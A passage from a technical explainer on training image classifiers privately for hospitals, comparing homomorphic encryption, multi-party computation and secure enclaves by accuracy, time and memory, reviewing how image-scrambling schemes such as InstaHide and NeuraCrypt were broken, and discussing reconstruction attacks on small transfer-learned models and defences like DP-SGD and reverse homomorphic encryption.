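Rounding can also stop a weight from updating. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.0005, the weight should change by 0.000005, about a third of the smallest step the system can store. Rounding to the nearest step would give 0 every time. Keller and Sun's random rounding moves the weight by a full step about one time in three, so the average change is correct.

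Homomorphic encryption causes a further loss of accuracy because it supports only addition and multiplication, which can compute polynomials but not the ReLU activation function. ReBoot replaces ReLU with the polynomial z² + z.

| z | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| z² + z | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 110 |

Pirillo and Colombo call this an approximation of ReLU, but the two functions are similar only near zero, so the network is in effect learning with a different activation function. Large values grow very quickly, which can make training unstable. When Mihara tested this activation on unencrypted breast cancer records, using one common way of scaling the data, training failed in all ten runs.

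Softmax, which turns a network's final scores into probabilities, needs exponentials and a division. ReBoot omits it and trains on the squared difference between the scores and the label, which makes the error a simple subtraction. But a score of 1.5 for the correct digit then counts as an error, even when the classification is right.

MPC systems can calculate ReLU with a comparison and approximate softmax closely. Knott and colleagues approximate the exponential eˣ as (1 + x/n)ⁿ, which becomes more accurate as n grows. With x = 1 and n = 256, this takes eight squarings and gives 2.713 instead of 2.718. Some earlier systems replaced softmax with a faster formula based on ReLU, but Keller and Sun found that it reduced accuracy too much to be worth the time saved.

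The size of the network may affect accuracy more than any of these errors. An encrypted network can exactly match the same network trained without encryption and still be much less accurate than the one a hospital would otherwise have used. ReBoot's largest network has three hidden layers, of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, and none of its networks has the convolutional layers that ordinary image classifiers use to detect local patterns. Shrinking MNIST images to 14 × 14 pixels also discards three-quarters of the pixels.

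### Who can read the finished model?

With homomorphic encryption, the cloud provider ends up with an encrypted model that only the hospital can decrypt. The provider still learns the network's structure, the batch schedule, the learning rate and how long each step takes. It cannot see whether training is going well, so the hospital must choose the settings in advance or periodically decrypt the model to check.

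Both ReBoot and Mihara's system assume that all the data belong to one key holder. If several hospitals encrypted their X-rays for the same key, whoever held it could decrypt all of them. To prevent this, the hospitals would have to split the key so that decryption needed everyone's agreement.

After training with MPC, each server holds shares of every weight, and anyone who collects enough shares can assemble the model without a decryption key. The hospitals have to agree beforehand who will receive the shares. They can also keep the weights split among the servers and have the servers answer queries by MPC, so that nobody ever holds the complete model.

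With a TEE, the weights are readable inside the processor, and the program running there determines where they are sent. So before training, the hospital should check that the attested program encrypts the finished model with a key that only the hospital holds.

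## What does encrypted training cost in accuracy, time and memory?

Encrypted training usually lowers a network's accuracy only slightly compared with training the same network unencrypted, often by less than one percentage point. But it takes so much computation that researchers have mostly trained small networks for a short time, and those networks would not be very accurate even without encryption. Khan and colleagues reviewed 26 systems for encrypted training and named efficiency and ease of use as the main obstacles to practical use.

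### Training is harder than prediction

Most published results on encrypted neural networks concern prediction. A developer trains a model on unencrypted images. A user then encrypts a new image, the server runs the model on the ciphertext, and only the user can decrypt the answer. This hides the user's image from the server but does not protect the training images.

Prediction is also much easier than training. The network runs once per image, its weights are fixed and usually unencrypted, and a small error in the scores matters only if it changes which class scores highest. Training takes thousands of steps, and each step starts from weights that contain errors from earlier steps.

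Three sets of results cover encrypted prediction on CIFAR-10. Shah, Virani and Srivastava (2026) used a network with one convolutional layer in *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision*. *NPUFHE* (2026) and Njungle and colleagues used the deeper ResNet-20.

| CIFAR-10, prediction only | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 54.1% | 56.1% | 7.6 s |
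| *NPUFHE* | 92.2% | 92.4% | 9.9 s |
| Njungle and colleagues | 92.2% | 92.8% | 8.9 s |

The time for *NPUFHE* was measured on a specialised accelerator chip, while an ordinary processor took 811 seconds. The time for Njungle and colleagues is the average per image in a batch of 512, which took about 76 minutes in total. The weights were unencrypted in all three cases, so the small drops in accuracy are not evidence of how much accuracy encrypted training loses.

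### MNIST with three servers

In 2022, Keller and Sun used MPC to train LeNet, a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on MNIST. They used three servers and assumed that no two would collude. The network reached 99% accuracy in about an hour and 99.2% after 25 passes through the data, which took about three and a half hours.

Most of their accuracy figures come from an emulator, a program that does the same arithmetic as MPC, with the same rounding, on unencrypted numbers. They then ran this LeNet configuration under real MPC and confirmed the emulator's result. Several earlier papers reported accuracy from ordinary training without making clear how closely it matched MPC's arithmetic.

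In the emulator, 16 binary digits after the point were enough for training with random rounding, and adding more did not improve accuracy. With only 8 digits, training diverged, meaning the loss grew instead of shrinking.

Communication between the servers was a much larger burden. They exchanged 765 gigabytes in each pass, or about 19,000 gigabytes over the whole run, roughly 400,000 times the size of the MNIST training images. Keller and Sun connected the servers by a fast local network, but a hospital would want different organisations to run them, perhaps in different cities. Sending the full 19,000 gigabytes over a single one-gigabit-per-second link would take about 42 hours.

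Protecting against a larger number of dishonest servers takes far more resources. The table gives Keller and Sun's figures for training LeNet for one pass through MNIST. They estimated most of these figures from ten batches.

| Servers | Dishonest servers tolerated | Time per pass | Data exchanged per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9 minutes | 765 GB |
| 4 | 1, even if it sends false values | 20 minutes | 2,945 GB |
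| 2 | 1 | 2.3 days | 51,770 GB |
| 3 | 2 | 4.1 days | 271,595 GB |
| 10 | 9 | 33 days | 13.9 million GB |

The 25 passes would take about 57 days with two servers, compared with three and a half hours with three. A hospital can therefore train much faster if it finds a third organisation that it trusts not to collude with the other two.

### CIFAR-10 with MPC

Keller and Sun also trained a version of AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. In the emulator, it reached 64.9% accuracy after ten passes, which they describe as within a few percentage points of ordinary training. Under real MPC with three servers, each pass took 27 minutes and required 771 gigabytes of communication, so ten passes would take about four and a half hours.

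*Spin* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses graphics processors to speed up MPC. The tests used two servers and compared Spin with Piranha, an earlier system that also uses graphics processors. The table shows accuracy after ten passes.

| Network and data | Spin, time per pass | Spin | Piranha, two servers | Unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 32 s | 97.5% | 96.6% | 97.8% |
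| LeNet, MNIST | 121 s | 98.9% | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 119 s | 54.8% | 37.0% | 55.2% |
| Reduced VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 804 s | 63.2% | 53.1% | 64.4% |

Spin lost between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points of accuracy compared with unencrypted training. Its AlexNet score is 10 points below Keller and Sun's, but the same network trained without encryption did only slightly better, so most of that difference must come from the network's design and training settings.

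The times leave out preparing the random numbers that the servers use up during training, such as Beaver triples, and this preparation can be most of the work. For one older two-server system, Keller and Sun list 283 seconds per pass for training and 19,333 seconds for preparation, 68 times as long. Their own estimate of 2.3 days per pass with two servers includes the preparation, so it can't be compared directly with Spin's two minutes for LeNet.

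### When an approximation ruins training

Jiang and colleagues attribute Piranha's low accuracy on CIFAR-10 mainly to rough approximations. The most difficult function is softmax, which divides the exponential of each of the network's ten scores by the sum of those exponentials. Division is slow under MPC, so Piranha reveals this sum to the servers and computes its reciprocal unencrypted. The servers therefore learn something about the scores that MPC should have hidden from them.

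Piranha's software also has a fully secure version of softmax, which approximates the reciprocal with a quadratic polynomial. Training with this version failed, and accuracy settled at about 10%, the same as random guessing.

A quadratic is too crude an approximation of 1/x. Systems of this kind usually subtract the highest score from all ten before taking exponentials, so the largest exponential is 1 and the sum lies between 1 and 10. Early in training the scores are similar, so the sum is close to 10 and its reciprocal is close to 0.1. The quadratic that best fits 1/x between 1 and 10 gives about 0.22 at x = 10. The ten probabilities would then add up to about 2.2 instead of 1, and every gradient calculated from them would be wrong.

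Keller and Sun saw a less extreme failure when they trained LeNet with CrypTen. Accuracy peaked at 96.7% after four passes, then training diverged, even with a low learning rate. They suspect the cause is CrypTen's approximation of the exponential function, which gives 0.01803 for e⁻⁴ instead of 0.01832. An error of less than 2% may be harmless in a single prediction but can build up over thousands of training steps. A hospital that adopts an MPC system should therefore check that the system can complete training on its network, which a successful prediction test would not show.

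### MNIST with homomorphic encryption

The homomorphic system ReBoot is much slower than three-server MPC and can handle only small networks. Pirillo and Colombo tested it on MNIST images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, using two server processors with 384 gigabytes of memory.

| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Time per training step | Estimated time per pass | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (32 neurons) | 94.6% | 190 s | 2.8 days | 76 GB |
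| 2 (64 and 32) | 96.4% | 630 s | 9.1 days | 181 GB |
| 3 (128, 64 and 32) | 96.8% | – | – | 214 GB |

The estimates assume batches of 48 images, so one pass through MNIST's 60,000 images takes 1,250 steps. Pirillo and Colombo list that batch size for their accuracy tests but don't state one for the timed steps. If the timed batches were smaller, a full pass would take longer than estimated.

The accuracy figures come from unencrypted training because encrypted training was so slow. Pirillo and Colombo first trained the smallest network on MNIST with and without encryption, three times each, and the training accuracy matched exactly. This is good evidence for the smallest network, but more error could build up in the longer calculations that deeper networks need.

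Ordinary networks of the same sizes scored 94.6%, 94.2% and 95.0% on MNIST, and ReBoot did as well or better in each case. This doesn't mean that ReBoot's restrictions improve learning. Adding a second hidden layer made the ordinary network slightly worse, which suggests that its settings were poorly chosen. On a harder set of handwritten Japanese characters, ReBoot's smallest network scored 76.6%, compared with 79.4% for the ordinary network of the same size.

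Ciphertexts take up much of the memory. The smallest network has 6,592 weights, which would need about 26 kilobytes unencrypted. ReBoot packs them into two ciphertexts totalling 52 megabytes, about 2,000 times as much. If each image and each label also needed a 26-megabyte ciphertext, the 60,000 training images in MNIST would take up about 1.6 terabytes, and their labels another 1.6 terabytes.

Ciphertext size also limits network size. Making a layer wider takes almost no extra time as long as its weights fit into one ciphertext. Beyond that, the system needs larger ciphertexts, and doubling their size more than doubles the time per step, which is why the second network in the table takes more than three times as long as the first. Pirillo and Colombo report 97.7% accuracy for a network trained on full-size MNIST images, but its first layer would need ciphertexts twice as large as any in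 the table.

### Faster training on a graphics processor

In November 2026, Mihara reported a fully encrypted training run on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The network, about the size of ReBoot's smallest, trained for ten passes on 4,800 shrunken MNIST images. The run took 49 minutes, or about 3 seconds per step with batches of 48. At that speed, one pass through all 60,000 MNIST training images would take about an hour.

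In a test of 100 steps, the same software took 48.7 times as long on an ordinary processor as on the graphics card, and both versions produced identical weights. Much of the speedup comes from running bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext, on the graphics card, where it took about half a second per ciphertext. Pirillo and Colombo had found that bootstrapping took up to 86% of a training step.

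The encrypted network scored 90.35%, and an unencrypted copy trained in the same way scored 90.41%, a difference of six test images. This is evidence that homomorphic encryption need not reduce accuracy over a complete training run, although the comparison used only one set of starting weights. Both scores are low for MNIST, where a simple linear classifier gets 88%, probably because each network was trained on only 8% of the training images.

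Mihara does not claim to outperform ReBoot, because the two systems use different security settings and no one has measured ReBoot on a graphics card. Security settings also affect comparisons with older results. According to Pirillo and Colombo, the encrypted MNIST training run that took 8 days used encryption that an attacker could break in about 2⁸⁰ operations. The usual standard of 2¹²⁸ requires larger ciphertexts, which slow training.

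### How far away is CIFAR-10?

In April 2026, Njungle and colleagues called the training of deep networks under homomorphic encryption "largely underexplored". They say this is because the server has to calculate gradients and update the weights on encrypted numbers, training needs many passes through the network, and the encrypted dataset takes up a lot of storage.

Their results for prediction give a rough idea of how long training would take. At 8.86 seconds per image, running ResNet-20 once on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take just over five days. A hundred passes would take about 17 months, not counting the time to calculate gradients. Each layer would also run more slowly in training, because the weights would have to be encrypted too, and multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number.

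ReBoot's simpler networks would not solve the problem. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, which ReBoot would pad to 4,096. Its larger ciphertexts have 65,536 slots, enough for only 16 neurons in the first hidden layer. Without convolutional layers, even a much wider network would do poorly on photographs.

The gap between prediction and training is much smaller in MPC than under homomorphic encryption. With the reduced VGG16 network, Spin classified 166 images per second and trained on about 62 per second, not counting preparation. This helps explain why researchers have trained CIFAR-10 networks with MPC but have mostly used homomorphic encryption only for prediction.

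### Small networks cost more accuracy than encryption

Encryption lowered the accuracy of Spin's best CIFAR-10 network by 1.2 percentage points. The unencrypted version scored only 64.4%, about 30 points below a good modern network, so most of the accuracy loss came from using an old, reduced network and training it for only ten passes. De and colleagues' differentially private network, which was not slowed by encryption, scored slightly higher, at 65.9%, even at ε = 2.

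The same limits matter much less on MNIST, which is easy even for a small network. A hospital that judged encrypted training by its MNIST scores would overestimate its accuracy on X-rays, which are much larger than the images in either dataset and much harder to classify.

### Training only the last layer

Using a public pre-trained network can reduce encrypted computation. The hospital runs the network on its own computers to turn each X-ray into a list of features. It then encrypts the features and the diagnoses, and the cloud trains only a final layer on them. Pirillo and Colombo cite six earlier studies that trained only the final layer, and consider this approach particularly well suited to CKKS.

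A single layer needs few multiplications in a row, so the cloud has to refresh the ciphertexts less often. The layer can also be small: CLIP represents an image as 768 numerical features, so a final layer for ten classes would have 7,680 weights, about as many as ReBoot's smallest network. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on noisy artificial versions of such features and reached 97.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their experiment did not use encryption, but it suggests that encrypted training of a final layer could come close to the accuracy of much larger networks.

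Software for encrypted training is still at an early stage. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (2025) calls its results preliminary, and its experiments ran on a server with 250 gigabytes of memory. The system stores each weight in a separate ciphertext, so a final layer of 7,680 weights would need 7,680 ciphertexts. ReBoot's packing method would fit them all into one.

Fixed features can also limit accuracy. In Mokhtari and colleagues' tests without DP, a web-trained model with fixed features scored about 5 points lower on chest X-rays and 10 points lower on retinal photographs than a pre-trained network with all its weights fine-tuned. The two models differ in other ways too, so fixed features may not explain the whole gap. A hospital whose images look unlike the public ones could save months of computation by fixing the features but get a noticeably worse classifier.

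## Can scrambled images replace real encryption?

Encrypted training is slow because every calculation has to work on hidden numbers. Some researchers have instead tried instance encoding, which aims to scramble each image so that people can't recognise it but an ordinary network can still learn from it at full speed. The hospital scrambles each X-ray and hands over only the scrambled version, and the recipient trains on it with ordinary software.

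### Shuffling pixels with a secret key

Tanaka (2018), in *Learnable Image Encryption*, proposed scrambling small blocks of an image with a secret key. Suppose a block has four grey pixels with brightness 200, 50, 120 and 180. The method works as follows:

1. Split each brightness into two numbers from 0 to 15. Since 200 = 12 × 16 + 8, it becomes 12 and 8. The whole block becomes 12, 8, 3, 2, 7, 8, 11, 4.
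2. Subtract some of these numbers from 15, at positions set by the key. Doing this to the first, fourth and seventh gives 3, 8, 3, 13, 7, 8, 4, 4.
3. Shuffle the numbers in an order set by the key, for example to 7, 3, 4, 13, 3, 8, 4, 8.
4. Join them in pairs to make four new pixels: 115, 77, 56 and 72.

Tanaka used blocks of 4 × 4 colour pixels, each split into 96 numbers. A network can learn from the scrambled images because the key scrambles every block in the same way, so a first layer that processes one block at a time can adapt to the shuffle. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.4% with the original images, 86.3% with the scrambled ones and 46.8% with an older image-encryption method.

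There are about 2⁵⁹⁴ ways to shuffle and reverse 96 numbers, too many to try. But an attacker who can get the hospital to scramble one chosen image can find the key from just three of its blocks. The first block is black, so it consists of 96 zeros, and every zero that the key reverses becomes 15. The other two blocks give each of the 96 positions a unique pair of numbers, which shows where the shuffle sent it. Real encryption has to withstand attackers who can choose what it encrypts.

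Chang and Case (2020), in *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated some attacks that used images chosen by the attacker and others that needed only the scrambled images. They also attacked a related scheme that leaves pixels in place but inverts their brightness and swaps their colour channels. They recovered much of the original image even when that scheme used a different key for each image.

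Later schemes also move whole blocks around the image, so an attacker has to reassemble them like a jigsaw puzzle. *A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-based Attack on Block-wise Image Encryption for Privacy-preserving DNNs* (2022) applies a puzzle solver to a scheme that cuts each image into 196 blocks and shuffles the pixels in every part of every block with the same key.

Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, found that scrambling images with a fixed key leaves patterns that a network can exploit. They cut scrambled animal photographs into pieces and trained a network to put the pieces back in order. The network could do this under several schemes, even where the scrambling had destroyed the picture's overall structure. When they changed the key after training, its accuracy fell towards chance, so it had been relying on those patterns. They also warn that the usual measures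 of how different a scrambled image looks do not establish that it resists reconstruction.

### Mixing images together

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed *InstaHide*, which hides each private image by blending it with others. In the version they consider more secure, each encoded image combines two private images with two or more public photographs, using random weights that add up to 1. The method then flips the sign of each pixel at random. The table shows an invented example with four pixels, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white).

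| | Weight | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private X-ray | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Another private X-ray | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Public photograph | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Another public photograph | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture | | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After random sign flips | | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

InstaHide mixes the private labels using the same weights. If the first X-ray shows an enlarged heart and the second a normal one, the new label is 0.4 "enlarged" and 0.3 "normal". InstaHide picks new partners, weights and sign flips for each pass through the data.

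| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5% | 94.8% |
| InstaHide, four images per mixture | 97.8% | 90.7% |
| InstaHide, six images per mixture | 97.3% | 89.8% |

InstaHide added less than 5% to the training time. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attacker would have to search through the possible combinations of public photographs. With ten million photographs, there are about 10¹⁴ combinations for mixtures of four images and 10²⁸ for mixtures of six.

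### How researchers recovered the images

Huang and colleagues released a public test, the *InstaHide Challenge*, with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images. Each encoding was a mixture of six images. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) recovered close copies of all 100 private images without searching for the public photographs.

Carlini and colleagues first removed the minus signs from all the pixels. A coin toss decides each sign, so an attacker learns nothing from it, as Huang and colleagues note in a footnote. Carlini's team then trained a network that recognised with 91% accuracy when two encodings shared a private image, and used it to group the encodings. Each private image had contributed to about 100 encodings. The team could work out most of the mixing weights from the mixed labels, which let them search for the private pixels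 that best explained all the encodings together, treating the public photographs as random noise.

Carlini and colleagues found that this attack works better with more public photographs in the mixture, because the sum of many photographs looks more like simple noise. *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) puts the computing cost at under $20.

In a revised version of their paper, Huang and colleagues reply that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, so it may not be feasible on a large dataset. The attack's timings partly support this. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, comparing all pairs of encodings took two hours on one graphics processor. For 50,000 images with the same number of encodings per image, that comparison would take about 57 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many processors.

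They also reply that the challenge published the encodings (the scrambled images), whereas hospitals would more typically share only gradients computed from them. An attacker would then have to recover the encodings first. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) argues that mixing k images hinders this step about as much as making the batch k times larger. This defends InstaHide only for uses in which the encodings are never published.

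Third, Huang and colleagues argue that the attack cannot work on a single encoding. Carlini and colleagues developed another attack that works on a single encoding if the attacker has all the public photographs. It restores the signs with a neural network, then finds the public photographs in the mixture and subtracts them. In a test with 9,900 public photographs, it identified all three that were in the mixture 69% of the time. Using random crops from a much larger collection, as Huang and colleagues advise, would make this search harder.

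Huang and colleagues write that they did not design InstaHide to be as strong as standard encryption. Carlini objects that they said this only after the attack. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* reports that altering the images before mixing them easily defeats the original attack, but also presents a new attack that breaks the altered version.

A scheme designed for X-rays was broken even faster. In *NeuraCrypt*, Yala, Esfahanizadeh and D'Oliveira (2021) proposed that each hospital encode its X-rays with a neural network whose random weights it keeps secret, then publish the encodings with readable diagnoses. They reported accuracy competitive with ordinary training and released a challenge to break the scheme. Two months later, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) solved the challenge perfectly in *NeuraCrypt is not private*. Their attack started with a 1% advantage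 over guessing and improved it step by step.

### What a useful encoding must reveal

Carlini and colleagues' paper on InstaHide also proves that no useful instance encoding can hide images as well as real encryption does. If an encoding preserves enough information to learn many tasks, an attacker can encode some X-rays of their own and train 20 classifiers on them, one to detect an enlarged heart, another a pacemaker, and so on. The attacker can then run the classifiers on one of the hospital's encodings to get 20 answers about the hidden X-ray.

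An attacker who has X-rays of two patients and wants to know which one the hospital encoded can compare these answers with both X-rays. If the two X-rays differ on 10 of the questions, and each classifier is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the attacker will pick the right patient about 99.9% of the time. Under real encryption, they could do no better than guess. Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because the classifiers' answers are encrypted too.

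This argument assumes that the attacker can run the encoding, as anyone can with InstaHide. If the encoding used a secret key, the attacker would need the hospital to encode the extra X-rays. The argument also assumes that the encoding works for many tasks. Replacing each X-ray with its diagnosis would allow perfect accuracy on that one task without distinguishing between patients with the same diagnosis, but the hospital would already need to know the diagnoses. Carlini and colleagues prove more generally that if an encoding for one task makes all images with the same label indistinguishable, someone could extract an almost perfect classifier from it.

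Another of their theorems applies to any method of encoding a whole dataset, but the leak it proves is tiny. An attacker can distinguish some pair of datasets that differ in one image, with an advantage over guessing of about 1/(3n) for n images. With 50,000 images, the attacker would be right 50.0007% of the time. Cryptographers would not accept even this small a leak, but it poses no practical threat to a patient.

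These theorems all concern telling images apart. They do not prove that an attacker can always reconstruct an image, so an encoding might still prevent reconstruction. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) calculates a minimum average error for any reconstruction, even by an attacker who knows exactly how the encoding works.

The protection an encoding gives depends on how much information it discards and how easily an attacker can guess that information. For example, suppose an encoding replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the difference between such pixels follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels. The attacker's best guess is that both pixels equal the average, which gives a typical error of 10 levels per pixel. If the standard deviation were only 2 levels, the typical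 error would be 1, and the encoding would hide almost nothing.

Hwang and colleagues tested their bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and no attack achieved a lower error than the bounds allow. But the bounds apply to the average error, so an individual image could be easier to recover. The researchers note that an image recovered with a large pixel error can still reveal sensitive content. The bounds also give no protection to Tanaka's scheme, because shuffling discards no information and anyone with the key can reverse it exactly.

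### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose block-wise schemes, some with weaknesses known since 2020. *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2025) shuffles the pixels in every block of every training and test image with one key. An attacker would need only two chosen blocks to work out that shuffle. *AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing* (2025) combines several steps, including shuffling pixels and blocks, inverting brightness and swapping colours, and claims that the added complexity makes images harder to reconstruct. Extra steps increase the number of possible keys, but Tanaka's scheme already had too many keys to try.

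Other recent schemes use a new key for each image, so that a stolen key puts fewer images at risk. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management* (2026) does this for models that label each part of an image. Changing the key also removes the fixed pattern that earlier attacks exploited, but this leaves the network without one to learn from.

In *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning via Dual Obfuscation*, Itabashi, Sawada and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy by fine-tuning a pre-trained network on CIFAR-10, with new keys for every image and every pass.

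| Share of blocks scrambled | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.44% |
| Half | 88.84% |
| All | 51.36% |

With half the blocks scrambled, an attack that reconstructs images from gradients recovered regions that looked like the original. With all of them scrambled, the recovered image was unrecognisable, but the network's accuracy fell by 47 percentage points. In Bao and Bindschaedler's experiments, fine-tuning a pre-trained network with differential privacy at ε = 1 reduced accuracy by only about half a percentage point. This method has a provable privacy guarantee, but it does not hide the images from the server.

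The test may also make the scrambling look stronger than it is. The attack recovers scrambled images, but Itabashi and colleagues did not try to unscramble them with a jigsaw solver. They enlarged each CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels across and shuffled pixels within squares of 8 × 8. Each square covered little more than one original pixel, so shuffling inside it hid very little. Itabashi and colleagues say their method does not guarantee protection against all reconstruction attacks.

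*CFE-PPAR* (2026), which scrambles video, also acknowledges that its method may be vulnerable to jigsaw solvers, because pixels within a block remain closely related. It therefore tests the method against an improved solver designed for small blocks.

### Why encrypted training is different

Homomorphic encryption and MPC come with precise claims about what an attacker can learn, proved under stated assumptions about collusion or the difficulty of a mathematical problem. The protection can fail if an assumption is false, but the hospital knows in advance which assumptions it is relying on.

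InstaHide had a mathematical argument too, but it concerned the hardest possible collections of pixels and, as Carlini points out, proves nothing about ordinary photographs. He also criticises the original paper for never defining privacy, which left the later challenge as the only clear claim anyone could test.

Standard encryption such as AES has no complete proof of security either. Carlini responds that its designers kept it as simple as possible so that others could analyse it. AES also has a precise goal and has withstood decades of attacks. The image-scrambling schemes have had far less scrutiny, and the best-known ones failed soon after experts examined them. As with heuristic defences against membership inference, resistance to known attacks does not show that a scheme will resist new ones.

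MPC servers produce only the model the hospitals agreed on, but Carlini and colleagues note that anyone with the encoded images can combine them with their own data and train as many other models as they like. A hospital also can't recall encodings it has published, so it should publish scrambled X-rays only if it would be willing to publish the originals.

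## Can encryption also stop attacks on the finished model?

Encrypted training normally ends with someone decrypting the model, which then leaks as much about its training data as any other model. A hospital could instead keep the weights encrypted while the model is in use, so an attacker who copies them gets only ciphertexts. It could also encrypt just part of the model, or alter the model's answers before users see them.

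### Rebuilding images from a small classifier

The most detailed test used classifiers trained on very few images. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, took pre-trained networks, replaced the last layer, and trained only the new layer on 10 or 40 images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, that is one or four images per class. A hospital could have similarly few images of a rare disease.

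These models leak because the last layer is almost a record of its training images. The pre-trained part of the network turns an image x into a list of features φ(x). One training step on B images changes the weights for class c by

(η/B) · Σ (y_c − p_c) · φ(x)

where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c, and y_c is 1 if x belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. Suppose there is one image per class and the network starts by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. The weights for "frog" then move by 0.9 times the frog's features, minus 0.1 times the features of each other image. An attacker who can turn features back into pixels can recover something close to the frog.

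The attack works as follows:

1. Train 2.56 million shadow models, each on a different small set of images similar to the target's.
2. Train a "reconstructor" network that takes a model's weights and the name of a class, and outputs an image resembling one that the model trained on.
3. Give the reconstructor the weights of the target model.

The attacker must know the training method, the number of training images and what kind of images they were, but does not need any of the images. Going by the timings in Maciazek's published code, training the shadow models for ten CIFAR-10 images takes about four and a half hours on an Apple M4 Pro chip. Training the reconstructor takes up to three days on one graphics card.

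A reconstruction can also resemble a training image by chance. Suppose a bland picture of a digit is close enough to 5% of all MNIST images to count as a match. An attacker who always submitted that picture, without looking at the model, would match at least one of 40 training images in 87% of cases. Maciazek and Allison therefore measured a false positive rate, which is how often the reconstructor gets a match from weights unrelated to the training images. The table shows the share of reconstructions that matched a real training image when the false positive rate was 1%.

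| | 10 training images | 40 training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA (recognising one person's face) | 38.5% | 4.3% |

Stopping training early did not help. The attack worked about equally well after one pass through the training images as after 512, so it does not depend on overfitting in the way membership inference often does. It also partly worked when the attacker guessed poorly about the data. A reconstructor trained on CIFAR-100 images matched 17.1% of CIFAR-10 training images, at a false positive rate of 4.4%. Starting the last layer from larger random weights hid the images, but only when the weights were large enough to make the classifier much less accurate.

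### What it cost DP-SGD to stop the attack

Maciazek and Allison then trained both the target models and the shadow models with DP-SGD, so the attacker had adapted to the defence. They counted the attack as stopped when it matched no more than 1.5% of images at a false positive rate of 1%. By that point, the reconstructions had lost most of their detail.

| | Largest ε that stopped the attack | Accuracy lost |
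|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 images | 7.2 | Over 30 points |
| MNIST, 40 images | 6.0 | Slightly over 10 points |
| CIFAR-10, 10 images | 15.5 | Over 30 points |
| CIFAR-10, 40 images | 41.8 | Slightly over 10 points |

The loss is so large because ten images produce very little signal. The network used for CIFAR-10 has 1,280 features, so its new last layer has 12,810 weights, including one bias per class. Judging by the values listed with the code, reaching ε = 15.5 takes a σ of about 1.2. The noise added at each step is then about 1.2 × √12,810 = 136 times the clipping limit in length, while the gradients of nine images add up to at most 9 times the limit.

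These values of ε are not comparable with those from the earlier benchmarks, which used δ = 10⁻⁵. Here δ was N^(−1.1) for N training images, or 0.08 for ten images, which is far too large for a meaningful guarantee. The same noise would give a larger ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. DP-SGD therefore acted mainly as a heuristic defence against one attack, although it still greatly reduced accuracy.

The case against DP is weaker with 40 images. Without a defence, the attack matched only about 5% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. DP reduced this to 1.5% but lowered accuracy by 10 points. A hospital might accept a looser standard and lose less accuracy. Maciazek and Allison acknowledge that DP can stop reconstruction with little or no loss of accuracy when the training set is large enough. But a hospital with thousands of X-rays may have only ten of a particular condition, and balancing the classes by discarding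 common cases would again leave it with a small training set.

### Reverse homomorphic encryption

A later version of the paper, *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption*, adds black-box reconstruction attacks, which use only the model's outputs, and proposes encryption as an alternative to DP-SGD. In ordinary encrypted prediction, the user's image is encrypted and the server can read the weights. The new scheme reverses this by encrypting the weights learned from the private data and leaving the image readable.

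Suppose the hospital wants to install its classifier on a scanner at another clinic. It trains the last layer on its own readable X-rays, encrypts the layer's weights W, and sends the ciphertext to the clinic along with the public part of the network. For each new X-ray, the scanner calculates the features φ(x) in the usual way and then uses them to compute the scores under encryption:

Enc(W) · φ(x) = Enc(W · φ(x))

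The result is an encrypted list of scores that only the holder of the secret key, in this example the hospital, can read. The hospital decrypts the scores and decides what to tell the clinic.

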